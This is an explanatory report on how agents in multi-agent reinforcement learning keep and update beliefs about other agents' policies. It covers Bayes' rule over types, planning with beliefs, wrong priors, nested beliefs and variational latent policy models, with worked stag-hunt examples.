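# Acting on uncertain beliefs about other agents' policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

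## Why an agent needs beliefs about other agents' policies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act. It observes its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, as robots in a warehouse or players at a poker table do. Each agent's reward then depends on what the others do, but an agent seldom knows how the others choose their actions. It may therefore keep a belief about them, which is a probability distribution over the ways they might be behaving. The agent revises this belief as it watches the others and takes it into account when it acts.

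### Several agents in one environment

The usual formal model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. In the standard form, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, follow, it consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, a reward function $r_i$ for each agent $i$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At every step the agents act simultaneously, the environment moves to a new state and each agent collects its reward. A policy $\pi_i$ is a rule that gives the probability of each of agent $i$'s actions after each history of observations. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and it tries to make the expected return as large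 as possible:

$$J_i(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots \,\big]$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the joint policy of all agents, and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward agent $i$ receives at step $t$. Because an agent's expected return depends on every agent's policy, the agent can only look for a best response, which is the policy with the highest expected return given the other agents' policies.

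In this report, the ego agent is the one whose belief and policy are under discussion, and every other agent is a co-player. A co-player that shares the ego agent's reward is a teammate, and one whose interests are opposed to the ego agent's is an opponent. Much of the literature calls all co-players "opponents", including partners. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace this usage to early work on competitive games such as chess.

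Agents often see only part of the state. The model is then a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent receives its own observation, or a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) if all the agents share one reward. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026), for example, two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each sees only the cells that are within a fixed radius and not behind walls. The latest observation is a poor basis for choosing actions in such a game, so a policy does better to use the whole history of observations. Lin and colleagues point out that even an agent that sees the full state needs the history to estimate other agents' policies when it cannot inspect them.

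Games also differ in how far the agents' interests agree. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies them by reward. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, in a common-reward game every agent receives the same reward, and in a general-sum game the rewards are unrestricted. Most general-sum games of interest are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a suite of test environments for mixed-motive games, gives supply chains, joint ventures and open-source coalitions as examples, and notes that benchmarks have covered such games less systematically than pure cooperation or pure competition.

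The standard mixed-motive example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners under separate interrogation can each stay silent (cooperate) or implicate the other (defect). With years in jail as negative reward, Murphy's version has these payoffs, the ego agent's first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Ego agent defects** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

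Defecting earns a prisoner 0 instead of −1 if the other stays silent, and −3 instead of −5 if the other defects. Since defection earns more in both cases, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Yet both prisoners would prefer mutual silence.

In a single round, the ego agent does not need a belief about the other prisoner's policy, because defection is the best response to every policy. When the game is repeated, the best response depends on the co-player's policy. Suppose the co-player follows tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Always cooperating against it earns −1 in every round, while always defecting earns 0 in the first round and −3 in every later round, so cooperation is the best response if $\gamma$ exceeds one third. Against a co-player that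 always defects, defection is the best response, because cooperating adds two years to each sentence.

### Non-stationarity and learning stability

Co-players that learn make matters worse, since their policies change while the ego agent is still adapting to them. To see the effect, take the simple case in which everyone observes the state and acts on it alone. The transition probabilities that the ego agent $i$ experiences are then, in Murphy's formulation,

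$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

The sum runs over every combination of actions $a_{-i}$ that the co-players might take. For each combination, $T$ gives the chance of reaching state $s'$, and the product gives the chance that the co-players choose that combination. If any $\pi_j$ changes, these weights change and so does $T_i$, even though the rules of the environment, $T$, stay the same. The expected reward also changes, because it is an average with the same weights (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*).

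This is called non-stationarity. The environment changes, as one agent experiences it, because other agents change their policies. Non-stationarity undermines the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms, which assume that transition and reward probabilities stay fixed. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent methods suffice if the co-players keep to fixed policies of this simple kind. If the co-players learn, the agents may keep adapting to each other indefinitely. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which one agent leans towards paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adjusts to the scissors, and so on.

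Researchers who say that a method makes learning "stable" may mean that returns do not swing widely or collapse during training, or that the agents' policies settle at an equilibrium. Petran and Edelkamp's evidence concerns returns. They trained foragers with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return each action will bring. In three of four configurations with one-step updates, some runs of the plain network failed, and the worst finished with 47% of what an evenly matched player would get. No run collapsed when the network also received a prediction of where the other forager was heading. But that forager followed a hand-written heuristic during training and was not learning, so the experiment cannot show whether the policies of two learners would settle.

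The relevant results on whether learning settles concern the policies themselves. Murphy describes two players with two actions each, who both adjust their policies in tiny steps along the gradient of their own expected reward. The policies do not always converge, but if they do, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Average rewards can be stable even when policies are not. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player's reward may average zero over every cycle while both policies keep changing. Neither stable policies nor stable rewards guarantee a good result. Two prisoners who have learned always to defect are at an equilibrium with steady returns of −3 a round.

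### Ignoring, guessing or keeping a belief

The simplest way to handle co-players is independent learning, which treats them as part of the environment and runs a single-agent algorithm. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners can perform satisfactorily in practice, although in theory they may fail to converge outside some special cases. Their weakness is that they fit a response to whatever mixture of behaviour they happened to experience. A recurrent policy, the natural alternative to an explicit belief, reduces this problem without explicitly modelling co-players, because it remembers the episode and can learn to react differently to different histories.

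An agent could also watch its own returns for signs that something has changed and then discount its old experience, but returns are a weak signal. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a speaker and a listener on a shared task and changed the task's reward function after 20,000 episodes. Their detector raised its first alarm after the change about 250 episodes later on average, but it had already raised about eleven false alarms before the change. A standard statistical test on the raw returns caught the change in only one run out of three. The experiment changed the task rather than a teammate's policy, but a drop in return looks much the same in both cases. Co-players' actions are more direct evidence about the co-players than returns are.

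An agent may use this evidence to form a point estimate, which is a single best guess of a co-player's policy with no measure of its uncertainty. Lin and colleagues write this estimate as $\hat{\pi}_{-i} = m(h_t)$, where $m$ is a model that takes in the history $h_t$, and use it as an input to the ego agent's policy. The oldest version is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player takes the frequencies of the other's past actions to be the other's policy and plays a best response to them. The player estimates the same 60% chance of rock, and so responds the same way, whether a co-player has chosen rock in 3 rounds out of 5 or 300 out of 500, even though 3 out of 5 could easily be luck.

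In what Albrecht and Stone call type-based reasoning, the ego agent starts with a set of types, each a complete hypothesis about a co-player's policy, and gives each a prior probability. As it observes the co-player's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the types that predicted them. If the types include the true policy or one close to it, a few observations can be enough to find it, whereas building a model from scratch can take many. The agent can also represent possible policies as vectors instead of a list of types. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes compressing a co-player's policy into a short vector and conditioning the ego agent's policy on it as a popular practice. The agent can't directly observe this vector, called a latent policy variable, so it has to learn to infer it. Some methods supply a single vector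 as though it were certain, while others keep a distribution over vectors. A belief-conditioned policy takes such a distribution as input, alongside the current observation.

This approach requires someone to choose the types or the training partners, and a best response to a distribution over policies is harder to compute than a best response to one policy. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) works out such a response for poker and calls the exact version "an ideal goal rather than a practical approach". Whether it is worth approximating depends on exactly what the agent does not know.

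### What the uncertainty is about

*Bayesian Poker* (Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah, 2013) separates the uncertainty in poker into the chance of the deal, the opponent's hidden cards and limited information about the opponent's style, such as a tendency to bluff. Southey and colleagues make similar distinctions and build their model around them. An opponent's raise may come from a cautious player with strong cards or a bluffer with weak ones, so it is evidence about both the cards and the style. If the hand ends with a fold, the cards stay hidden, and the model must add up the probability of the observed betting over every set of cards the opponent could have held before it can compare strategies.

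Uncertainty about a co-player's policy is epistemic because more observation would reduce it, and what the agent learns in one hand remains useful in the next while the policy stays the same. Observation can also reduce uncertainty about the co-player's private information, but seeing this hand's cards helps the agent infer the next hand's cards only through what it reveals about the policy. An agent that knew both the policy and the cards might still not know whether the co-player will bluff in this hand, because a policy may be random by design. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, so more observation cannot reduce it.

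An agent that confuses randomness, policy change and hidden information will draw the wrong conclusions about its co-players. One unexpected action from a co-player with a random policy does not prove that the policy has changed. A co-player that looks erratic may be responding quite regularly to something the ego agent cannot see.

### Stag or hare

A small game lets us measure the difference between a guess and a belief. Two hunters choose at the same moment. Hunting stag gives a reward of 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always gives 3. Stag is therefore the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 3/4. One hunter, the ego agent, believes that its partner is either a stag type, which hunts stag 90% of the time, or a hare type, which hunts stag 20% of the time. It gives the stag type probability 0.6.

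Averaged over both types, the chance that the partner hunts stag is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Hunting stag is then worth 4 × 0.62 = 2.48, so hare, at 3, is the better choice. An agent that considers only the likelier type expects 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from stag, hunts it, and on average gets 0.52 less per round than it would from hare. The agent was right to give the stag type a probability of 0.6, but compared with hare, stag gains only 0.6 with a stag-type partner and loses 2.2 with a hare-type one. Southey and colleagues warn more generally that if a distribution has several peaks, a best response to any one of them may be a poor response to the whole distribution.

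How sure must the agent be? If $b$ is the probability of the stag type, stag is worth

$$4\,[\,0.9\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)\,] = 0.8 + 2.8\,b$$

which exceeds 3 only when $b$ is above 2.2/2.8, or about 0.79. Between 0.5 and 0.79 the agent that commits to the likelier type hunts stag and should not.

A single-number summary can be enough for one round. An agent that kept only the average, 0.62, would also choose hare, because the expected payoff in one round depends only on that average. When more rounds follow, the average omits how much the agent could still learn about its partner's policy. The partner's next action, counted as 1 for stag and 0 for hare, has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. Half of this is aleatoric, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the partner's type. The other half is epistemic and comes from not knowing the type. A partner known to hunt stag exactly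 62% of the time would be just as unpredictable in this round, but the agent would have nothing more to learn about its policy.

An agent that knew its partner's type before choosing would hunt stag with a stag-type partner and hare with a hare-type one, averaging 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.36 a round. Always hunting hare, the safe choice, earns 3, so learning the type can add at most 0.36 a round, before subtracting any payoff the agent gives up to learn it.

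## Updating a belief by Bayes' rule and planning with it

The hunter can collect more of that 0.36 a round if its belief improves quickly and it gives up little to improve it. Bayes' rule determines how the belief should change after each observation. To calculate the value of a change, the agent has to plan while accounting for its own future beliefs. We can do this calculation exactly in small games, and neural-network methods approximate it.

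### Bayes' rule over types

Let $b_t(\theta)$ be the probability the ego agent gives to type $\theta$ after history $h_t$, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy of that type. When the agent sees the co-player take action $a_j$, its new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_t)\, b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_j \mid h_t)\, b_t(\theta')}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each type's old probability by the probability that this type would take the observed action, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If the partner hunts stag, the products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the stag type and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the hare type, so the hunter's belief in the stag type rises from 0.6 to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87. If the partner hunts hare, the products are 0.06 and 0.32, and the belief falls to 0.16. Hunting hare is the stronger evidence because it divides the odds on the stag type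 by 8, whereas hunting stag multiplies them by only 4.5.

Over many rounds, the rule multiplies the probabilities that a type gave to each action so far. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) calls this the product posterior. It assumes that the co-player keeps one type throughout. The co-player's behaviour can still change under this assumption, because a type can be any program that turns a history into action probabilities, including a program that learns. But if the co-player switches between types, the rule can fail. In one of the paper's examples, one type always plays A, another always plays B, and a coin toss chooses between them every round. Once both actions have appeared, each type has given probability zero to one of them, so both types have probability zero and the belief is undefined.

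Adding the probabilities over the rounds, instead of multiplying them, fixes this case but makes others worse. Suppose one type always plays A, the other plays A half the time, and the co-player is always the first type. The sum's probability for the right type settles at 2/3, while the product's approaches 1. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum recovers the true mixture of types if, in the long run, the types stop randomising and stop choosing the same actions as each other. The two hunting types do neither, so the product is the right choice for them as long as the partner's type is fixed.

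An agent with several co-players usually keeps a separate belief about each one, which loses any correlation between their types. For example, if two co-players each redraw one of two equally likely types every round but never have the same type, separate beliefs end up assigning a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations, even though two of them never occur. A joint belief over combinations avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of co-players.

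### The belief as part of the state

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined this kind of updating with reinforcement learning, in an approach now known as interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning. Their agent is also uncertain about the rules of the environment and keeps a belief about those too. The idea is easier to see if the agent knows the rules, faces one co-player whose action it observes at every step, and considers only types that react to the current state. (If a type reacts to earlier events, the state has to carry a summary of them.)

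The agent treats the environment state $s$ and its belief $b$ as one enlarged state $(s, b)$. From there, it expects the co-player to choose $a_j$ with probability

$$\bar{\pi}(a_j \mid s, b) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s)$$

The enlarged state has its own reward function and its own transition function:

$$R^+(s,b,a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \bar{\pi}(a_j \mid s,b)\; r_i(s,a_i,a_j)$$

$$T^+(s',b' \mid s,b,a_i) = \sum_{a_j:\; b^{a_j} = b'} \bar{\pi}(a_j \mid s,b)\; T(s' \mid s,a_i,a_j)$$

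Here $b^{a_j}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces after the agent sees $a_j$. The only randomness in the next belief comes from the co-player's action, because the update itself is deterministic. The best achievable return then satisfies the usual Bellman equation, which values a state by the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ R^+(s,b,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s',b'} T^+(s',b' \mid s,b,a_i)\, V(s',b') \Big]$$

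A policy that attains this value is Bayes-optimal. It has the highest expected return under the prior, counting the rewards the agent earns while it is still learning about the co-player.

Enlarging the state also removes the non-stationarity that independent learners face. The function $T^+$ stays fixed because a change in the agent's expectations is a move from one enlarged state to another. But this holds only relative to the prior. If the co-player learns in a way that none of the types allows for, the agent's $T^+$ is wrong.

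### What a test is worth

The Bellman equation includes no separate reward for learning. Information matters only through the value of the next belief, $V(s', b')$, and it has positive value only if some possible observation would change the agent's action. As Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) state in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, a Bayes-optimal agent therefore gathers information about others if and only if doing so raises the reward it expects to collect in the time left.

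The stag game has a single environment state, so the enlarged state is just $b$. Suppose the hunter can see what its partner does only by hunting stag itself. At a belief of 0.6, hunting stag gives an expected reward 0.52 lower than hunting hare in that round. With probability 0.62, the hunter sees its partner hunt stag. Its belief then rises to 0.87, and the expected reward from stag rises to 0.8 + 2.8 × 0.87, or about 3.24 a round. With probability 0.38, it sees its partner hunt hare and goes back to hunting hare for 3 a round. The expected reward in each later round is therefore about 3.15, which is 0.15 more than the hunter would get by always hunting hare.

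If the hunter doesn't discount later rewards, three later rounds add 0.44, which is less than it gives up by testing, and four add 0.59. Testing is therefore worthwhile with four or more later rounds, even if the hunter never updates its belief again. A hunter that keeps updating returns to hare if it sees a stag and then a hare, because its belief drops to 0.46. For this hunter, three later rounds are enough, and over all four rounds, including the test, it can expect 0.14 more than from hare alone.

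Averaged over what the hunter might see, its belief that the partner is a stag type is still 0.6 after the test. The whole gain comes from the cases in which the hunter sees a stag and changes its mind. If it could watch its partner while hunting hare, it would do that instead, since it would get the same information without giving up any reward.

Whether an agent runs a test also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a hunter starts with a belief of 0.3. Seeing its partner choose stag once would raise that belief to 0.66, still below the 0.79 at which stag becomes the better choice, so no single observation can change what the hunter does. A planner that looks only one update ahead therefore assigns the test no value and never runs it. But seeing stag twice in a row would raise the belief to 0.90, and in a 20-round game the hunter does better by testing in the hope of seeing this.

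Chalkiadakis and Boutilier used a one-update planner like this and a second approximation that estimates the value of learning exactly how good each action is. They tested both in a two-player penalty game where each player has three actions. The players receive 10 each if they coordinate on either of two good action pairs and 2 each if they coordinate on a safe pair. If one aims for the first good pair and the other for the second, each loses 20. The payoffs were noisy, and the agents had to learn them as well.

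Three rival methods biased their exploration towards the best equilibria and reached one in nearly all of their 30 runs. But they incurred so many penalties that both Bayesian agents accumulated significantly more discounted reward. At a discount factor of 0.95, the one-update planner reached a good pair in only 14 runs and chose the safe pair in the other 16. With a penalty of 100 and better prior information about the payoffs, the two Bayesian agents chose the safe pair in 22 and 23 runs. So a method that accounts for the reward lost while learning may deliberately forgo the best equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.75, however, a general-purpose learner called WoLF-PHC earned more reward than the second Bayesian agent.

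Both players in these games were learners of the same kind, but each Bayesian agent predicted its partner from the frequencies of past actions, as fictitious play does, so its model did not represent the partner's learning. The good results show that a rough belief can be useful in small games, but they are little evidence of how well an accurate one would have done.

### Priors and wrong type sets

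*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) defines Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination (HBA), a general type-based method for a single agent acting among unfamiliar co-players. The user supplies a set of types for each co-player. HBA updates its belief over these types, builds a tree of possible future actions and beliefs, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The name refers to Bellman's equation and to John Harsanyi, who introduced types into game theory in the 1960s.

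The choice of prior can affect an agent's payoff long after the evidence has identified the other agent's type. Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA in all 78 distinct two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. They gave HBA ten types, including the co-player's true type, and one of ten priors. HBA often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases in under 20. The choice of prior still often made a significant difference to its average payoff, even in games of 10,000 rounds.

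The prior mattered because the co-player was adapting too. Different priors led HBA to different opening moves, and the co-player's responses could lead to different patterns of play. If HBA planned far enough ahead, it could recognize a poor pattern and act to change it. Planning a little further, but still not far enough, sometimes made the prior matter more. In those cases the types differed only in what they would do several rounds later, so a very short-sighted agent had treated them alike whatever its prior.

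A prior that favoured types against which HBA could earn a lot consistently raised its payoff compared with a uniform prior, even though the prior was unrelated to the co-player's true type. A prior concentrated on a random half of the types had no consistent effect. Albrecht and colleagues liken the benefit to optimism in exploration: the agent starts by acting as if the co-player were a type it could do well with, and quickly corrects itself if it is wrong. In these games, however, the true type was always on HBA's list, which is a strong assumption to make about an unfamiliar co-player.

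Without it, the belief can become confident but wrong. Suppose the partner in the stag game hunts stag at random in 62% of rounds, and the hunter can observe it without giving up any reward. Neither the 90% type nor the 20% type is correct, but the 90% type fits better. Each observation multiplies the odds on the 90% type by about 1.15 on (geometric) average, so the belief in that type approaches certainty. The hunter ends up expecting 3.6 a round from stag but receiving 2.48. It would have done better to keep its prior of 0.6 and hunt hare.

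A posterior gives each type's probability relative to the other types, so one type can have nearly all the probability because the others predicted worse, and still describe the co-player poorly. Albrecht and colleagues therefore propose a separate statistical test, which compares the co-player's actions with actions sampled from the agent's hypothesis. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, measure the loss from a wrong belief as the gap between the payoff from acting on it and the best payoff available against the true type.

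Wrong types do no harm if they lead to the right actions. Suppose a co-player alternates left, right, left, right, and the task ends as soon as the ego agent makes the same choice as the co-player. The agent considers two types for the co-player, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, yet the agent finishes by the second round. If its only type instead alternates in the opposite order, the agent chooses the wrong side every time and never finishes, though it always expects to succeed on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues give a general condition for a type set to be harmless. An agent using the set must move through equivalent states with the same probabilities as an agent that always knows the true types. The two agents then have the same chance of finishing the task within any given number of steps.

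### When updating leads to correct predictions

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves the classic result on when beliefs become accurate in repeated games. The theorem requires that every event with positive probability under the players' actual strategies, including events that concern the whole infinite future, also has positive probability under the player's prior belief. For example, it is enough to give the co-player's actual policy any positive probability. The player's predictions of future play then become arbitrarily accurate. If all the players satisfy this condition, know their own payoffs and play best responses, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. This is stability in the stronger of the two senses, since it concerns behaviour as well as returns.

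An agent can predict another agent's behaviour accurately without knowing how that agent would respond to actions it hasn't tried. Albrecht and colleagues describe a co-player that cooperates whenever the ego agent cooperated in the previous round. After the ego agent defects, the co-player starts defecting permanently with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. An ego agent that always cooperates predicts this co-player perfectly but never learns the co-player's type. It can get evidence about the type only by defecting, which may end cooperation permanently.

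No prior can cover every strategy that a co-player might use. For any rule that predicts whether the co-player will go left or right, some strategy goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of at most one half, and right otherwise. Against that strategy, the rule is off by at least one half in every round. The player therefore has to hope that its co-player uses a strategy that its prior covers.

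Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this hope conflicts with the assumption that everyone plays a best response. Suppose the strategies each player takes seriously form a reasonably diverse set, chosen without regard to the payoffs and by the same criteria for both players. Then, in many repeated games, each player's best response is a strategy that the other had ruled out.

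The working paper, Nachbar (1996), gives an example in matching pennies, where the first player wins if the two coins match and the second wins if they differ. Each player believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin. A best response is to observe the other's first move and then bet that the other will repeat it, but this strategy is not one of those three. Suppose both open with heads. Each then expects the other to play heads again, so the first player stays with heads and the second switches to tails for good. After seeing one head and one tail, the first player can only conclude that the other is tossing a fair coin. Every choice is equally good against a fair coin, so the first player may as well keep playing heads. It then loses every round, and no run of tails can change its belief, because a fair coin can produce any run.

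Nachbar shows that such failures are possible but does not claim they are likely. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that, for convergence, players need to be able to learn only optimal play. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

The stag game is a coordination game in which the prior can decide which equilibrium play settles at. If both hunters reason as the ego agent does, start from a belief of 0.6, and see each other's choices for free, both hunt hare in the first round. Each belief then falls to 0.16, and they keep hunting hare for 3 a round. Had both started from 0.8, just above the threshold, they would have hunted stag in every round and earned 4 a round. Play settles at an equilibrium in both cases, although neither hunter is one of the types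 the other considers.

The hunters can do better when learning about each other means risking a lower payoff. If each can see the other's choice only by hunting stag, and enough rounds remain, both hunt stag in the first round to learn what the other does. Each sees the other hunt stag, so both continue to hunt it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An ego agent that knew how its partner was reasoning could also move them both from hunting hare to hunting stag. Suppose again that observation doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, and that the partner starts with a belief of 0.6 and updates it as before. If the ego agent hunts stag in the first round, it hunts alone and gets nothing instead of the 3 it would get from hare. But the partner's belief rises to 0.87, so the partner hunts stag from the second round on, and the ego agent gets 4 a round instead of 3. Its total payoff is therefore higher if at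 least four rounds follow the first. The ego agent hunts stag in the first round to change the partner's belief, and learns nothing new by doing so.

To plan this, the ego agent needs a belief about its partner's belief. If the partner plans the same way, it needs a belief about the ego agent's belief about the partner's belief, and so on. The interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set out in 2005, stops this regress at a chosen depth. The agent is uncertain about both the environment and the co-player's model of the world, which can include the co-player's own belief. A level-0 agent has no model of how others reason and treats their behaviour as noise. A level-1 agent has a belief about level-0 co-players, a level-2 agent has a belief about level-1 co-players, and so on. The hunter that makes the sacrifice reasons one level above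 its partner.

Each level of nesting adds computation, because the agent must solve its co-player's planning problem before it can predict the co-player's actions. With ten candidate models at every level, a level-3 agent must solve 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 such problems before its own, unless some of them are identical. Agents in an I-POMDP also receive only noisy signals of the state and of each other's actions. Albrecht and colleagues note that this makes the model very general but requires considerably more computation than a model in which agents observe the state and each other's actions directly.

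Cutting off the regress also reduces accuracy. An agent at any level assumes that its co-player reasons less deeply than it does, so two agents at the same level are both wrong about each other. Nachbar had reached a similar conclusion about rational learners in general, writing that "some degree of naiveté is unavoidable."

### Why exact planning stops at small problems

The stag game is easy because its belief is a single number that depends only on how often the partner has hunted stag and hare. Most games have neither property. With two players, two actions each and three rounds, a player can face 21 histories, counting the empty one at the start, and so has $2^{21}$, or about two million, deterministic policies. A fourth round raises the number to $2^{85}$. A prior over all of these is infeasible, and a short list of types may leave out the true policy.

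Even with a short list, HBA's computing time grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states, and with the number of steps it looks ahead. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, so a tree ten steps deep has about $10^{14}$ branches, before counting chance events in the environment. The agent can search fewer steps ahead, but then it may miss the value of information that takes several steps to collect, as the hunter at 0.3 does. It can also sample a few branches or models instead of trying them all. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier sampled five models at a time, and they report that looking even one update ahead took up to 25 times as long per decision as their sampling method.

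According to Zintgraf and colleagues, exact solution is intractable for all but the smallest tasks, and earlier approximations also work only in small environments. Their method, MeLIBA, trains one neural network to approximate the belief update and another to choose actions based on the resulting belief.

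## Learning a latent variable that represents another agent's policy

A neural network can replace an explicit list of types. It learns from recorded games how co-players differ and summarises each one in a latent policy variable, the vector $z$. During training, the numbers in $z$ come to represent whatever helps predict the co-player, without anyone defining their meaning in advance.

### From history to latent variable and back

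Most designs use two networks. An encoder turns the ego agent's history into a distribution over $z$, and a decoder turns a value of $z$ into predictions about the co-player. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the standard version, training repeats these steps:

1. The ego agent plays an episode with a co-player from a training population and stores what happened.
2. The encoder, a recurrent network, processes the history $\tau_t$ one step at a time. After step $t$ it outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each component of $z$. These define a Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid \tau_t)$, which serves as the approximate posterior.
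3. The program draws a value $z = \mu_t + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Writing the draw this way lets the training algorithm calculate how a small change in $\mu_t$ or $\sigma_t$ would change the prediction.
4. The decoder takes this $z$, together with the situation the co-player faces, and outputs a probability for each action the co-player could take.
5. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the co-player's recorded actions and adjusts both networks.

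After training, the agent needs only the encoder. One pass through it replaces the sum over types in Bayes' rule and takes the same time regardless of the size of the training population. In the stag game, a one-dimensional $z$ might represent how often a partner hunts stag. High values would decode to the 90% type, low values to the 20% type, and values in between to partners not on any predefined list.

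### The evidence lower bound

If only prediction counted, the encoder would do best to shrink $\sigma_t$ to zero after a single observation and bet everything on the value of $z$ that fits best. VAEs avoid this by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound. Let $x$ be the co-player's actions that the decoder has to predict, $p(z)$ the prior and $p(x \mid z)$ the probability the decoder gives to $x$. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of $x$ averaged over all values of $z$:

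$$\log p(x) = \log \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

This integral is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns it into an average over the encoder's distribution:

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \tau_t)}\!\left[ \frac{p(x \mid z)\, p(z)}{q(z \mid \tau_t)} \right]$$

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

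$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \tau_t)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau_t)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The prediction term is high when the values of $z$ to which the encoder assigns high probability also make the co-player's actual actions likely. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and is zero only if the two are the same. Moving the posterior further from the prior therefore improves the objective only when the prediction term rises by more than the KL penalty.

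The two hunting types show the trade-off. Suppose the prior belief in the stag type is 0.6 and the partner has just hunted stag. Here are three possible new beliefs, in natural logarithms:

| New belief in the stag type | Prediction term | KL term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (no change) | −0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.87 (Bayes' rule) | −0.30 | 0.18 | −0.48 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | −0.11 | 0.51 | −0.62 |

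The bound is highest when $q$ is the posterior given by Bayes' rule, and it then equals $\log 0.62$, where 0.62 is the probability that the hunter gave to seeing stag. The true posterior always gives the highest bound, because the gap between $\log p(x)$ and the bound is exactly the KL divergence from $q$ to $p(z \mid x)$. If the encoder sees the same actions that the decoder must predict, raising the bound pushes $q$ towards this posterior, as closely as a Gaussian can match it.

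Bayes' rule can also be applied one observation at a time, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next observation, a procedure called Bayesian filtering. Zintgraf and colleagues use this in MeLIBA by replacing $p(z)$ in the KL term with the encoder's previous posterior $q(z \mid \tau_{t-1})$, starting from a standard Gaussian. The KL term then penalises only the latest change in belief, so an unchanged belief incurs no penalty and a revision needs support from new evidence. With a fixed prior, the KL term would penalise the belief's whole distance from that prior at every step.

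MeLIBA only imitates filtering. Its decoder predicts the co-player's remaining actions in the game instead of the action just observed, because the ego agent's return depends on what the co-player will do next. MeLIBA also gives its KL term a weight of only 0.05. Both departures from filtering affect how reliable the latent variable's variance is.

### Learning from information the agent will not have later

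An encoder that takes the co-player's observations and actions as input is of little use to an agent that cannot see them. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) presents one such encoder and another that receives only the ego agent's observations, actions and rewards, plus a signal that the episode has ended. Both are trained with a decoder that predicts the co-player's actions, which are available in training. The second encoder thus learns to infer from the ego agent's data what the first can read directly from the co-player's.

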